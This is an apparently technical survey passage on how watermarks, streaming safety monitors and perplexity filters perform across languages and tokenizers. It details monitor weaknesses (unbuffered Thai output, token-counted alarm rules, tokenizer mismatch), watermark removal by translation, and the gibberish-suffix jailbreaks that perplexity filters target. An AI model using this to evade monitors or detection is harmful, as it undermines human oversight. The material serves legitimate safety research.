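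The paper proves that a fixed list of biases is ideal only if the best adjustment for each token is the same in every context, apart from a shift that applies to all tokens equally. This is roughly true of a token that ends an answer, but far from true of a fragment that begins most words in a language. A list learned from English answers also contains little evidence about Hindi tokens, because the model rarely produces them in those answers. The developer would have to learn a new list for a model with a different vocabulary, because the old biases would apply to unrelated tokens.

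## Watermarks as a test of token-level interventions across languages

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of tokens. Anyone with the secret key can later test whether the model probably wrote a text. Watermarks don't prevent harmful output, but they matter here because researchers have measured them across languages more carefully than any other token-level method. This is partly because a detector gives each text a score, so nobody has to judge answers in eleven languages.

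Watermarks are also in wide use. Since August 2, 2026, the EU has required AI providers serving its market to mark AI-generated content. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), about 190 organisations have signed the related code of practice. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide.

### How a green list works

Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the standard watermarking method, known as KGW, in 2023. *TripPattern* (Moon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps. Before each token, the program combines a secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to seed a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. The program adds a bias δ to the logit of every green token and then samples as usual. Because the seed depends on the preceding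 token, the same token can be green in one place and red in another.

Suppose a model has written "The sky was" and one of the four likely next words is green, with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. The probabilities are invented.

| Next token | List | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | Red | 40% | 14% |
| overcast | Green | 30% | 76% |
| dark | Red | 20% | 7% |
| clear | Red | 10% | 3% |

The detector needs the key and the tokenizer but not the model. It tokenizes the text, rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. With G green tokens out of L, the score is

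z = (G − γL) ÷ √(Lγ(1 − γ))

An ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green tokens. If it contains 80, z is 4.9, a score that would occur by chance about once in two million texts if tokens were independent. A 50-token extract with the same proportion of green tokens scores only 2.4, so short texts are hard to classify.

The watermark also works only when the model gives substantial probability to more than one next token. If the model gives a red token a probability of 99%, the same bias lowers it only to 93%, and the text gains almost no evidence of the watermark.

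### What fragmentation should do to a green list

Splitting a text into more tokens gives the detector more tokens to count, but the model often has almost no choice about tokens in the middle of a character or word. GPT-4's tokenizer uses 4.78 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, so the Hindi version of the 200-token passage would have about 956. If each of them left the model as much choice as an English token does, z would rise from 4.9 to 10.7. If only 200 did and the other 756 left no choice, those 756 would be green a quarter of the time by chance. The text would then have 269 green tokens, compared with 239 expected by chance, and z would fall to 2.2. Real texts lie somewhere between these extremes, so we can't tell from arithmetic alone whether fragmentation helps or hurts detection.

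The risk to quality is clearer. If the Hindi fragment E0 A4 is on the red list, a bias of 2 can lower its probability from 90% to 55%. An unlucky red-green split in English replaces one plausible word with another, but in heavily fragmented Hindi it can lead the model to write characters outside Devanagari.

Fragments can also cause false alarms. Mohamed and Gubri (2025) found in *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?* that a single token made up 21.5% of all tokens in their Tamil texts under Llama 3's tokenizer. They attribute such cases to fragments that many characters share. Suppose a person writes 200 tokens of Tamil and the green list never changes. About 43 of those tokens would be the same fragment. If the fragment is green, the text has about 82 green tokens and a z of 5.3, so human writing looks watermarked. If it is red, z is about −1.8, and a real watermark becomes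 harder to detect. A list that changes with the preceding token reduces the problem, but less so when the fragment often follows the same token.

Mohamed and Gubri correct this by replacing γ with the share of green tokens in 500 human-written texts in the same language, measured with the same key. In the example, that share would be about 0.41, and the human text would score close to zero.

### Watermarks in the random draw

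SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, leaves the logits unchanged and changes the source of randomness. Claude's watermark is a version of it. In a simplified, one-round form, the program draws two candidate tokens from the model's probabilities. The key and the preceding words assign every token a 0 or a 1. A candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0, and the program settles ties at random. The full method runs several such rounds as a tournament.

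Suppose the model gives "grey" 60% and "overcast" 40%. If only "overcast" has a 1, it wins unless both draws are "grey", so its probability rises to 64%. If only "grey" has a 1, its probability rises to 84%. If both have the same value, the probabilities don't change. Averaged over all four assignments, "grey" still has a probability of exactly 60%, but the winner has a 1 in 62% of cases instead of 50%, and the detector tests for this excess.

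When one token has all the probability, both candidates are that token and the excess disappears. SynthID-Text therefore depends, as a green list does, on positions where more than one token is plausible. Anthropic says that its watermark is sparser in factual passages and code, and that detection works poorly on small samples.

### The eleven-language audit

*Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, August 2026) tested six watermarks in English, Dutch, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Turkish, Vietnamese, Hindi, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. KGW, Unigram and X-SIR use green lists. Unigram's list never changes, and X-SIR gives words with the same meaning in different languages the same colour. The other three, DIP, SynthID-Text and EXPEdit, are designed to leave the model's probabilities unchanged on average.

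The researchers ran each watermark on three open models: Mistral NeMo 12B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B. The base versions, which only continue text, received translations of the same sentences. The instruction-tuned versions, which answer requests, received prompts written by native speakers. For each combination of language, watermark, model and version, the researchers generated 500 pairs of texts, each pair with one watermarked text and one without the watermark, or about 200,000 texts in total.

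The table shows the share of watermarked texts that the detector caught, averaged over the eleven languages. The detector used a single threshold for all languages, at which it wrongly flagged 1% of the pooled unwatermarked texts.

| Watermark | Mistral, base | Gemma, base | Qwen, base | Mistral, tuned | Gemma, tuned | Qwen, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 99.2% | 96.9% | 96.5% | 62.6% | 38.9% | 68.9% |
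| Unigram | 86.8% | 0.0% | 89.8% | 31.1% | 3.7% | 54.6% |
| X-SIR | 78.4% | 76.6% | 21.5% | 26.6% | 8.1% | 4.3% |
| DIP | 97.5% | 96.3% | 93.1% | 45.5% | 19.6% | 51.3% |
| SynthID-Text | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 90.5% | 60.2% | 94.1% |
| EXPEdit | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 57.7% | 22.5% | 49.6% |

On base models, four of the six watermarks (KGW, DIP, SynthID-Text and EXPEdit) worked well in every language, never falling below 79.8%. This is good evidence that token-level interventions can work across scripts, at least in languages with plenty of training data.

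The audit is less informative about fragmentation. Outputs were 100 to 200 tokens long in every language, so a Hindi sample had about as many tokens as an English one but probably less text. In ordinary use, the same answer would take more tokens in Hindi, giving the detector more to count. Also, none of the eleven languages has as little vocabulary coverage as Odia has in Llama 2.

Detection was much worse on instruction-tuned models, perhaps because they are more certain of their next token. This would also explain why most of the watermarks changed the tuned models' text so little. Nemecek and colleagues instead attribute the worse detection mostly to badly placed thresholds, and suggest that the answers had higher entropy, meaning that the model spread its probability over more tokens. Their explanation is less likely, because giving each language its own threshold raised KGW's detection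 rate on the tuned Gemma model only from 38.9% to 41.1%, and higher entropy should make a watermark easier to embed.

The size of the drop depends on the test. Moon and colleagues used KGW with a bias of 3 on four instruction-tuned models and detected 92.4% to 100% of watermarked texts in English, Korean, German and Spanish, at a 5% false-alarm rate. The detection rate for Korean was never more than one percentage point below the lowest rate for a European language. At the same false-alarm rate, Nemecek and colleagues detected 61.6% to 86.0% with KGW on tuned models.

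### A detection rate of zero with the signal intact

Unigram on the base Gemma model had a detection rate of 0% in all eleven languages because the detection threshold was too high. The watermark was still present, since the AUC (the probability that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random unwatermarked one) averaged 0.986, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The shared threshold was set so that at most 55 of 5,500 unwatermarked outputs could exceed it. Some of these outputs were in the wrong language and had extremely high scores, which pushed the threshold up to 14.14. A 200-token text gets exactly this score if every token is green and the green list covers half the vocabulary. Outputs that scored this high probably repeated a few tokens that happened to be green, and a fixed list counts every repetition.

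Separate thresholds for each language raised the average detection rate to 79.9%. Nine languages reached at least 95.8%, while Hindi and Vietnamese stayed at zero. Removing the wrong-language texts worked better. The shared threshold fell to 4.53, average detection rose to 98.7%, and no language was below 97.4%. Wrong-language output caused this failure, and without it all eleven languages could share one threshold.

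For X-SIR on the base Qwen model, the problem was instead the shared detection threshold. At that threshold, X-SIR caught 82% of watermarked texts in Hindi, 17% in English and 5% in Portuguese. Removing wrong-language text made no difference, but using a separate threshold for each language raised the average from 21.5% to 79.4%. Detection rose by 52 percentage points in English and fell by 29 in Hindi. The Hindi rate fell because Hindi's own threshold was higher than the shared one. The shared threshold had therefore been falsely flagging more than 1% of unwatermarked Hindi texts, so the high detection rate in Hindi came with more false positives.

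All these thresholds are based on unwatermarked text from the same model. In practice, a detector must mainly avoid flagging human writing, so a provider would also need human-written samples in each language, like those Mohamed and Gubri used.

### Which languages fare worst

With EXPEdit on the tuned Mistral model, English had the lowest detection rate of all eleven languages, at 23.8%. Under each of the six watermarks, that model's lowest rate was in English, French or Spanish. KGW's lowest was 38.6%, in French, and Unigram's was 2.2%, in Spanish. One possible reason is that the model predicts the next word with more certainty in the languages it handles best, which leaves the watermark less room to influence the choice, but the audit didn't test this.

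Nemecek and colleagues report that detection gaps follow language families. Among combinations with more than trivial variation, differences between families accounted for 89.4% of the variation between languages on base models and 88.1% on tuned ones. High percentages are partly expected because six of the eight families contain a single language, and random groupings of the same sizes average about 70%. The observed shares are still higher than chance would usually produce. However, the "Turkic" and "Indic" results come only from Turkish and Hindi, so they may not hold for other languages in those families.

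Script is a weaker guide to watermark detection than language family. Grouping languages by Latin or non-Latin script separated high from low detection better than chance in only 1 of 18 combinations of watermark and tuned model, compared with 8 of 18 when they were grouped as Indo-European or not.

### What the gaps follow

To look for causes, Nemecek and colleagues compared the results with properties of each language and model, including fertility (here, tokens per sentence), the share of unwatermarked outputs in the requested language, and whether the script was Latin. The table gives selected results as the share of variation that each property explains by itself. These shares can overlap, and each is calculated from 33 combinations of language and model.

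| Outcome | Fertility | Staying in the language | Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, KGW, base | 2% | 60% | 3% |
| Detection, EXPEdit, base | 83% | 0% | 5% |
| Detection, KGW, tuned | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| Similarity to unwatermarked text, KGW, base | 39% | 3% | 14% |
| Similarity to unwatermarked text, Unigram, tuned | 46% | 10% | 5% |
| Preserved fluency, Unigram, tuned | 56% | 2% | 8% |

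On base models, detection rates mostly tracked how often the model stayed in the requested language. When asked for Turkish, the base Qwen model stayed in the language in only 57.2% of outputs, and its KGW detection rate was also lowest for Turkish, at 88.0%. Nemecek and colleagues reason that a model with a weak grasp of a language drifts out of it and has fewer usable choices for the watermark to influence. The same pattern appeared for SynthID-Text and DIP.

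This account explains small gaps better than large ones. On base models, SynthID-Text detected at least 99% of texts in every language, so there was little variation to explain. On tuned models, where the gaps were large, staying in the language explained almost none of the variation, except for X-SIR. The tuned Mistral model stayed in Hindi in 52.2% of its unwatermarked outputs and in French in 91.4%, yet KGW detection was lowest in French.

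The link between fertility and quality is more consistent. A green-list watermark intervenes at every token, so higher fertility means more interventions per sentence. MAUVE measures how closely two collections of text resemble each other, with 1 meaning identical. With Unigram on the base Qwen model, it averaged 0.73 across all languages but was 0.12 for Hindi. Fertility also predicted the loss of fluency, measured with a separate language model, but not BERTScore, which compares the meaning of paired outputs. Watermarking therefore seems to affect wording and fluency more when text is split into more tokens, but there is no sign that it changes meaning more.

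The Latin-script indicator was statistically significant in only 2 of 24 tests of detection and MAUVE, both for KGW. This is consistent with the first section, where some languages that share a script had very different token counts. Fertility may also be a proxy for complex word structure. The audit could not separate word structure from tokenization because Turkish was its only language with long chains of suffixes.

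*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) found a similar quality gap even among languages that tokenizers handle fairly well. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote Wikipedia paragraphs with a sampling-based watermark. At the same detection strength, the text lost more meaning in Spanish, French and Russian than in English. The paper suggests this happened because the model had less training in those languages, or because the tool for comparing meanings was more accurate in English.

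### Quality costs and possible fixes

SynthID-Text and EXPEdit, which are supposed to leave the probabilities unchanged, altered the text most. On base models, SynthID-Text's average MAUVE was between 0.10 and 0.19, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 for DIP. Nemecek and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers only the average probability of the next token, not a finite collection of texts. The distortion was smaller on tuned models but varied widely. SynthID-Text scored 0.99 on the tuned Gemma model, but on the tuned Mistral model it averaged 0.72 and fell to 0.07 in Arabic.

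This conflicts with what Anthropic reports for Claude. Its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, and a Google DeepMind experiment with live Gemini traffic found no significant difference in user ratings. The two kinds of evidence are hard to compare because the audit measured statistical similarity on models of at most 12 billion parameters, while the companies asked whether people noticed a difference in much larger models. Anthropic gives no results by language, so a negative effect in Hindi or Arabic remains possible.

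In the audit, watermarking changed the share of outputs in the requested language by more than five percentage points in 2 of 33 model-language pairs for base models and 12 of 33 for tuned models. The largest drop was 15.6 points, for Arabic on the tuned Mistral model. By contrast, *TextSeal* (2026) found no significant increase in script errors or refusals when it watermarked the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. That model uses GPT-4o's vocabulary, which covers Hindi well, so the result doesn't extend to heavily fragmented text.

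Larger models may not solve these problems. If detection depends on the model staying in the language, detection gaps between languages should shrink as models improve. Quality gaps should remain if quality depends on fertility, because a larger model with the same tokenizer splits text the same way. Nemecek and colleagues tested three watermarks on the base version of Qwen2.5 72B, which shares its tokenizer with the 7B model, and confirmed neither prediction. KGW's lowest detection rate fell from 88.0% with the 7B model (in Turkish) to 79.4% with the 72B model (in Dutch), and the lowest rates for SynthID-Text and X-SIR also fell slightly. Average MAUVE rose for all three watermarks, most of all for SynthID-Text, from 0.18 to 0.39. The trial covered too few cases to show whether quality gaps between languages persist, but the rise in MAUVE with the same tokenizer shows that fertility doesn't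 determine quality by itself.

Some newer designs adjust the watermark to the language. Moon and colleagues exempt many short tokens from the watermark pattern, reasoning that these are often common words or word parts. In three of four Korean tests, this made the text more predictable to a separate model, which they treat as a sign of better quality. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) varies the depth of a SynthID-style tournament according to how predictable the next part of speech is in each language. Across six languages and two types of text, the method had an AUC of 0.996 and changed predictability less than eight other watermarks. However, it needs a text corpus and a program that labels parts of speech, which may be hard to find for the languages that tokenizers handle worst.

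### When someone translates the text

Translation replaces nearly every token, so it removes most of the evidence of a watermark. *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (2024) showed that translating a model's answer could reduce detection to the level of guessing. It proposed a defence, X-SIR, that aims to give a word and its translations the same colour. If "house" and its translations are all green, some of the pattern should survive. Deployed watermarks have the same weakness. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that the watermark may be undetectable after someone translates Claude's text, although a translation that Claude writes does carry a watermark.

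Mohamed and Gubri tested the X-SIR defence in 17 languages. They generated watermarked English text with Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model, and translated it with Google Translate. The average AUC was 0.79 for high-resource languages, 0.72 for medium-resource ones and 0.69 for low-resource ones. Tamil was lowest at 0.56, close to chance.

They attribute the problem to the tokenizer's vocabulary. X-SIR can only group words that are single tokens, and as few as 0.13% of dictionary words in Hebrew were single tokens. Across three models, languages with more whole-word tokens kept more of the watermark.

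This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because plain KGW, which doesn't group words, showed a similar decline. Its AUC averaged 0.73 in high-resource languages and 0.67 in low-resource ones. When Mohamed and Gubri added word groups to KGW, the averages rose to 0.79 and 0.74, so the gap stayed about the same. Under X-SIR, Hebrew did better than Hindi and Japanese despite its tiny share of whole-word tokens. Something besides failed grouping must contribute, such as how much of the original wording each translation preserves.

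The proposed remedy, STEAM, is applied during detection and leaves the watermark unchanged. It translates a suspect text into up to 20 of 133 languages, scores each version with that language's own γ, and keeps the highest score. A search program chooses each language to try based on the grammar and sound systems of those already tried. If the text was originally in English, translating it back into English restores many of the original tokens.

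| Language of the translated text | KGW alone | KGW with STEAM |
|---|---|---|
| French | 22.4% | 58.2% |
| Hindi | 12.0% | 64.4% |
| Korean | 21.0% | 46.0% |
| Tamil | 8.2% | 50.4% |

These are detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate. STEAM removes most of the disadvantage of Hindi and Tamil, although it still misses between 36% and 54% of the texts in these four languages. Its AUC was at least 0.967 in all 17 languages and stayed above 0.94 when the detector used a different translation system from the one that produced the text. After a second translation into another language, the average AUC fell to 0.88. STEAM also needs a translator for the language and was not designed to detect paraphrased text.

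### Watermarks without a tokenizer

If tokenizers caused all of the unevenness, watermarks that don't use a tokenizer should perform equally well across languages. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with watermarks that alter characters after the text is complete. They replace characters with lookalikes, such as the Latin "a" with the Cyrillic "а", or insert characters that take up no space on the screen. A secret key determines the changes.

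Capacity is the average number of hidden bits a character can carry. A character with k interchangeable forms carries log₂ k bits, so one with four forms carries two bits and one with no lookalike carries none. The researchers calculated the average for the same 1,012 sentences in 40 language varieties and 24 scripts.

English and Swahili had the highest capacity, at 7.09 bits per character, and Khmer had the lowest, at 2.14. Script accounted for 96% of the variation, although 20 of the 24 scripts had only one language, which makes a high figure easier to reach. Among the 11 languages in Latin script, those with more resources had no detectable advantage. The gap exists because Unicode includes many alternative forms of Latin, Greek and Arabic letters, often for compatibility with older systems or for mathematics, but few for the scripts of South and South-East Asia.

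Copying and pasting can remove the invisible characters, and this loss widened the gap between the highest and lowest capacity from 3.3-fold to 8.5-fold. A detector then needed about 2 characters of English or Persian to recognise the watermark, but 93 of Lao. These are best-case figures, because the detector had the original text for comparison. Combining several standard clean-up steps erased the watermark in every language.

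The two audits therefore found that script explained little of the gap between languages for token-based watermarks but nearly all of it for character-based ones. Such a gap does not by itself show that the tokenizer caused it, and a character-based method can have a larger gap than a token-based one.

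## Monitors that read text token by token

A monitor, or guard model, is a classifier that checks a language model's input or output for harmful content without changing the probability of any token. Most monitors run only once the response is complete, but by then a user watching the text appear has already read it. A streaming monitor scores the text as the model produces it, so a program can stop a response partway through. This monitor must classify unfinished text, which may end in the middle of a character in scripts that the tokenizer splits heavily.

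### How Qwen3Guard-Stream works

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes two monitors that Alibaba's Qwen team built on the same language models. Qwen3Guard-Gen reads a complete prompt or response and writes a verdict. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which judges a response as it is generated, adds small classifiers, called heads, to the last layer of a Qwen3 model. The two can be compared to estimate how much performance is lost by judging a response before it is complete. Both come in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

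When a new token arrives, Qwen3Guard-Stream computes its hidden state h, which also reflects the earlier text. The response head then calculates

x = LayerNorm(W₁h)

P(safe, controversial, unsafe) = softmax(W₂x)

W₁ and W₂ are matrices learned in training, and LayerNorm rescales the numbers to a standard range. A parallel output gives the type of harm, such as violence or self-harm. A separate head classifies the user's prompt, but only at the prompt's last token.

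The program flags a response when two tokens in a row are labelled unsafe or controversial. If five tokens are labelled safe, unsafe, safe, unsafe and unsafe, it ignores the single unsafe label at the second token and flags the response at the fifth. "Controversial" counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

To train the response head, Zhao and colleagues needed a label for every token. They truncated each harmful response after every token and had several models continue it. If Qwen3Guard-Gen classified at least 85% of the continuations as unsafe or controversial, a larger model classified the truncated response without a continuation. They labeled the first token at which both tests indicated harm, and every token after it, as harmful. In about 86% of 813 unsafe responses, the first token the monitor flagged was in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the first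 unsafe one.

### Results by language

The Qwen team says Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but it tested prompts in 40 languages and responses in 17. Chinese and English make up 48.5% of the training data for the whole-response version, and 13 languages make up 94.4%. Thai makes up 2.5%, while Hindi, if included at all, is part of the remaining 5.6%. For most languages, the monitor relies on the underlying Qwen3 model's earlier training.

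The response test comes from *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025). It uses the same English conversations translated into 16 other languages, so differences in subject matter cannot explain differences between languages. The table gives F1 in strict mode, a score out of 100 that combines the share of flagged responses that are harmful with the share of harmful responses that the monitor flags. The last three columns show how much F1 changes when the monitor reads token by token.

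| Language | Gen, 8B | Stream, 8B | Change, 8B | Change, 4B | Change, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78.4 | 76.6 | −1.8 | −3.2 | +0.4 |
| Spanish | 77.3 | 76.2 | −1.1 | −3.7 | −2.7 |
| Russian | 78.2 | 76.8 | −1.4 | −2.3 | −1.4 |
| Arabic | 77.2 | 76.0 | −1.2 | −2.7 | −4.4 |
| Chinese | 76.6 | 75.5 | −1.1 | −1.4 | −1.8 |
| Japanese | 76.9 | 73.0 | −3.9 | −2.2 | −5.8 |
| Korean | 77.8 | 74.5 | −3.3 | −3.1 | −5.7 |
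| Eight others | 77.0 | 74.3 | −2.7 | −2.9 | −4.0 |

Monitors lose a few points in most languages when they read token by token. The largest and smallest models lose the most in Japanese and Korean. Word order could be one reason, because both languages put the verb and any negation at the end of the sentence. A streaming monitor can flag a sentence before it reaches the negation, and the flag stands even if the sentence turns out to be a refusal. But the 4-billion-parameter model loses less in Japanese than in English, so the pattern may not be reliable.

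The test provides little evidence about fragmentation because the last row averages Hindi and Thai, the two languages that would be most informative, with Czech, Dutch, German, Polish, Portuguese and Swedish.

The prompt test covers more languages, and its results depend heavily on model size. Qwen3Guard-Stream's smallest version had an F1 of 91.1 in English but averaged 61.5 across the 30 languages that Zhao and colleagues do not list separately. The largest version had 92.6 in English and averaged 81.9 across the same 30 languages. All three sizes use the same tokenizer, so most of the smallest model's shortfall must come from something a larger model can overcome.

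Switching from strict to loose mode also affects languages unequally. In the largest version, it lowers F1 on prompts by 11 points in Spanish, 18 in Russian, 23 in English and 36 in Arabic. A developer who chooses the mode by testing on English prompts would therefore get a different trade-off in Arabic.

Whole-text monitors can have much larger gaps. Kumar and colleagues measured the share of toxic texts that several of them caught in public datasets.

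| Monitor | English | Thai | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuoGuard | 93.7% | 9.3% | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40.0% | 11.5% | 9.6% |
| Aegis-Defensive | 80.3% | 67.3% | 62.8% |

The datasets differ between languages, and these rates ignore false alarms, so a monitor that flags too much could score well. Still, waiting for the complete text does not make a monitor reliable in Thai. Kumar and colleagues trained their own monitor, PolyGuard, on 1.91 million samples in 17 languages, 1.47 million of them machine-translated. On their benchmark, its F1 for harmful responses was 74.1, compared with 65.7 for Llama Guard 3.

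### Forecasting harm, waiting for a sentence, or reading the generator

Qwen3Guard-Stream learns to find the token at which a response becomes unsafe. StreamGuard, which Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, introduced, instead predicts how harmful the rest of the response is likely to be. For each training prefix, four models wrote four continuations each, and a judge model gave every continuation a score from 0 to 1. The average of the 16 scores is the training target:

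v = (1/16) × Σ score of continuation m

If 12 continuations score 1 and four score 0, the target is 0.75, even if the prefix contains nothing harmful yet.

At 8 billion parameters, StreamGuard had an average F1 of 81.9 on standard English response tests, compared with 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. It missed 4.9% of the Qwen team's 813 unsafe responses, while Qwen3Guard-Stream missed 7.9%. Their false alarm rates were similar on harmless responses that resemble harmful ones (4.5% for StreamGuard and 4.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream).

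Forecasting should suit byte fragments better than boundary labels do, because an average over likely continuations should barely change after a fragment as common as E0 A4 in Hindi. A boundary label may have to mark one fragment of a character as safe and the next as unsafe. Kavumba and colleagues also found that training with labels at far fewer positions gave almost the same results, so a developer could place labels only where characters end. The researchers did not test either idea in a fragmented script.

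*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions. Its program holds text in a buffer until it reaches a punctuation mark, then checks everything written so far before showing the new chunk to the user, while the main model continues with the next chunk. Over five test sets, SentGuard flagged an average of 90.5% of unsafe responses within two chunks, with false alarms on 7.4% of safe ones. The averages for Qwen3Guard-Stream were 69.6% and 9.3%.

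A chunk is a better unit than a token for comparing languages, but SentGuard's rule for finding chunks recognises commas, full stops, question marks and exclamation marks only in their English and Chinese forms. Hindi normally ends a sentence with a danda (।) and Amharic with four dots (።), while Thai usually has no sentence-ending punctuation. A Thai response could therefore stay in the buffer until the model finished it. Adding the Hindi and Amharic marks to the rule would fix the problem for those languages but not for Thai. Yu and colleagues report no results by language.

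*PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does not use a second language model. Instead, it trains a small classifier on the hidden states of three layers of the model writing the response. One version classifies each position independently. Others keep a running summary of earlier positions, using moving averages or a small recurrent network. On a model with 122 billion parameters, PGuard slowed output by about 0.8% to 2.3%. In tests on unsafe responses, 86.3% of its detections came within the first tenth of the response. This measure is comparable across languages because a tenth of a response contains about the same amount of content however the tokenizer splits it.

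Lin and colleagues also compared several monitors on multilingual tests. The table gives average F1 for responses. Both PGuard versions in the table are based on Qwen3-8B, as are the Qwen3Guard monitors.

| Monitor | General tests | PolyGuard test, 17 languages | RTP-LX test, 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 86.6 | 78.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 83.0 | 77.0 | 85.5 |
| PGuard, moving averages | 85.8 | 76.6 | 83.4 |
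| PGuard, no memory | 81.5 | 68.5 | 89.8 |
| PolyGuard | 76.9 | 74.9 | 76.9 |

No design is consistently best. PGuard without memory ranks last on one multilingual test and first on the other, so the choice of test matters at least as much as whether a monitor waits for the full response. The averages also don't show how well the monitors work in individual languages.

PGuard has separate thresholds for each type of harm, for prompts and responses, and for text and images, but not for each language. Its false-alarm rates on harmless conversations are not broken down by language, nor are those in the main results for the other three streaming monitors. As with watermarks, a shared threshold could hide large differences between languages.

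### Rules counted in tokens

Streaming monitors use many rules that count tokens. Qwen3Guard-Stream requires two alarms in a row, and PGuard can save computing time by scoring only every tenth token. Another system, CARE, deletes unsafe text and has the model try again. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues combined CARE with Qwen3Guard-Stream and a 40-token buffer, which raised the share of safe responses from 47.5% to 85.7%.

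The next table converts such rules into words, using the token counts per word from the first section. None of these monitors uses the tokenizers of GPT-4, GPT-4o or Llama 2, so the table shows only how the rules would scale.

| Rule | English | Nepali, GPT-4o | Nepali, GPT-4 | Odia, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 1.6 words | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 10 tokens | 8 words | 4.3 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
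| 40 tokens | 32 words | 17 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| 50 tokens | 40 words | 22 | 7.2 | 2.8 |

Shorter tokens make it easier to meet a requirement for consecutive alarms. In Odia, two tokens in a row can be two bytes of the same letter, so the second alarm adds almost no evidence. Splitting a text into more tokens also creates more chances for a false alarm. Suppose each token has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm. Two alarms in a row would then occur in about 2% of texts with 200 tokens, but in 9% of texts with 956 tokens, the length of the same passage in Hindi under GPT-4's tokenizer. Real scores are not independent, because neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context, so these figures show only the direction of the effect, not its size.

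Requiring a longer run of alarms would reduce the problem, but the number of detections lost would depend on the monitor. Among texts flagged by PGuard with moving averages, which give it a memory of earlier tokens, about 93% had at least 50 high-risk tokens in a row, compared with 60% to 69% without memory. A developer using the version with memory could therefore require a run of 50 tokens and lose few detections. The requirement would still be stricter in English, where 50 tokens is a short paragraph, than in Nepali, where it could be a single sentence.

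One safety advantage of short tokens is that less harmful text appears before a monitor reacts. If the monitor reacts ten tokens late, an English reader may have seen eight harmful words, while a Nepali reader under GPT-4's tokenizer has seen one or two. With a fixed buffer, short tokens are a disadvantage, because 40 tokens may hold a whole English sentence but only part of a Nepali one. If the program can withdraw only buffered text, the beginning of the harmful Nepali sentence stays on the screen.

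Tokens that contain only part of a character cause a separate problem. If every token is one byte and every character has three bytes, two out of three tokens leave a character incomplete. The monitor can still classify the earlier text, but the new token may add nothing it can interpret. Scoring every tenth token does not help, because only one check in three would fall at the end of a character. Waiting for the character to finish avoids the problem and delays the check by at most two tokens.

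### When the monitor and the generator use different tokenizers

Qwen3Guard-Stream can take tokens directly from a model that shares its vocabulary. With any other model, even a newer one from the same family, such as Qwen 3.6, the program must decode the output to text and tokenize it again for the monitor.

This is harder for text that is still being generated. Suppose the generator uses the toy vocabulary from the first section after three merges, and the monitor uses it after all six. The generator writes और ("and") as four tokens: E0 A4, 94, E0 A4 and B0. After the first token, there is no complete character to pass on. After the second, the text is औ, which the monitor's tokenizer encodes as one token. The third adds only part of a character. After the fourth, the text is और, which the monitor's tokenizer encodes as a single token different from the one for औ.

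The monitor has already processed a token that no longer belongs in the canonical tokenization. The program can remove that token and recompute the hidden state, which takes time, or add र as a separate token. Adding र is faster but gives the monitor a sequence that was rare or absent in its training data. The same problem occurs in English when a generator writes *an* and then *d*, but it should be more common in scripts that the two tokenizers split very differently.

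To compare monitors, Kavumba and colleagues revealed each response one Qwen token at a time, decoded the text so far, and skipped any step that did not end in valid UTF-8. They also attached their training targets to decoded text instead of token positions, so monitors with different tokenizers could learn from the same data. A Gemma 3 monitor trained on these transferred targets had an F1 of 81.3 on response tests, compared with 80.2 for a Llama 3 monitor of similar size trained without transfer. The Gemma monitor missed fewer unsafe responses (3.5% vs. 5.5%) but intervened late more often (4.2% vs. 1.6%). The result shows that training data can move between tokenizers without much loss in English, where most tokens are readable.

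SentGuard largely avoids the mismatch by passing complete chunks of text to the monitor. PGuard avoids it entirely by using the generator's own hidden states, but a developer has to train a new classifier for every generator, even within the same model family.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds improbable, whatever the text means. For a text of N tokens,

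perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after the ones before it. Low perplexity means that the model predicts the text well.

Researchers proposed perplexity filters in 2023, when automated attacks on chat models worked by adding strings of gibberish to harmful requests. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested two versions on five open models. One measured the perplexity of the whole prompt, and the other rejected a prompt if any window of ten tokens had high perplexity. Both detect strange text, whether or not it is harmful. Jain and colleagues set each threshold at the highest perplexity among the harmful English requests in AdvBench, so all those requests passed by design.

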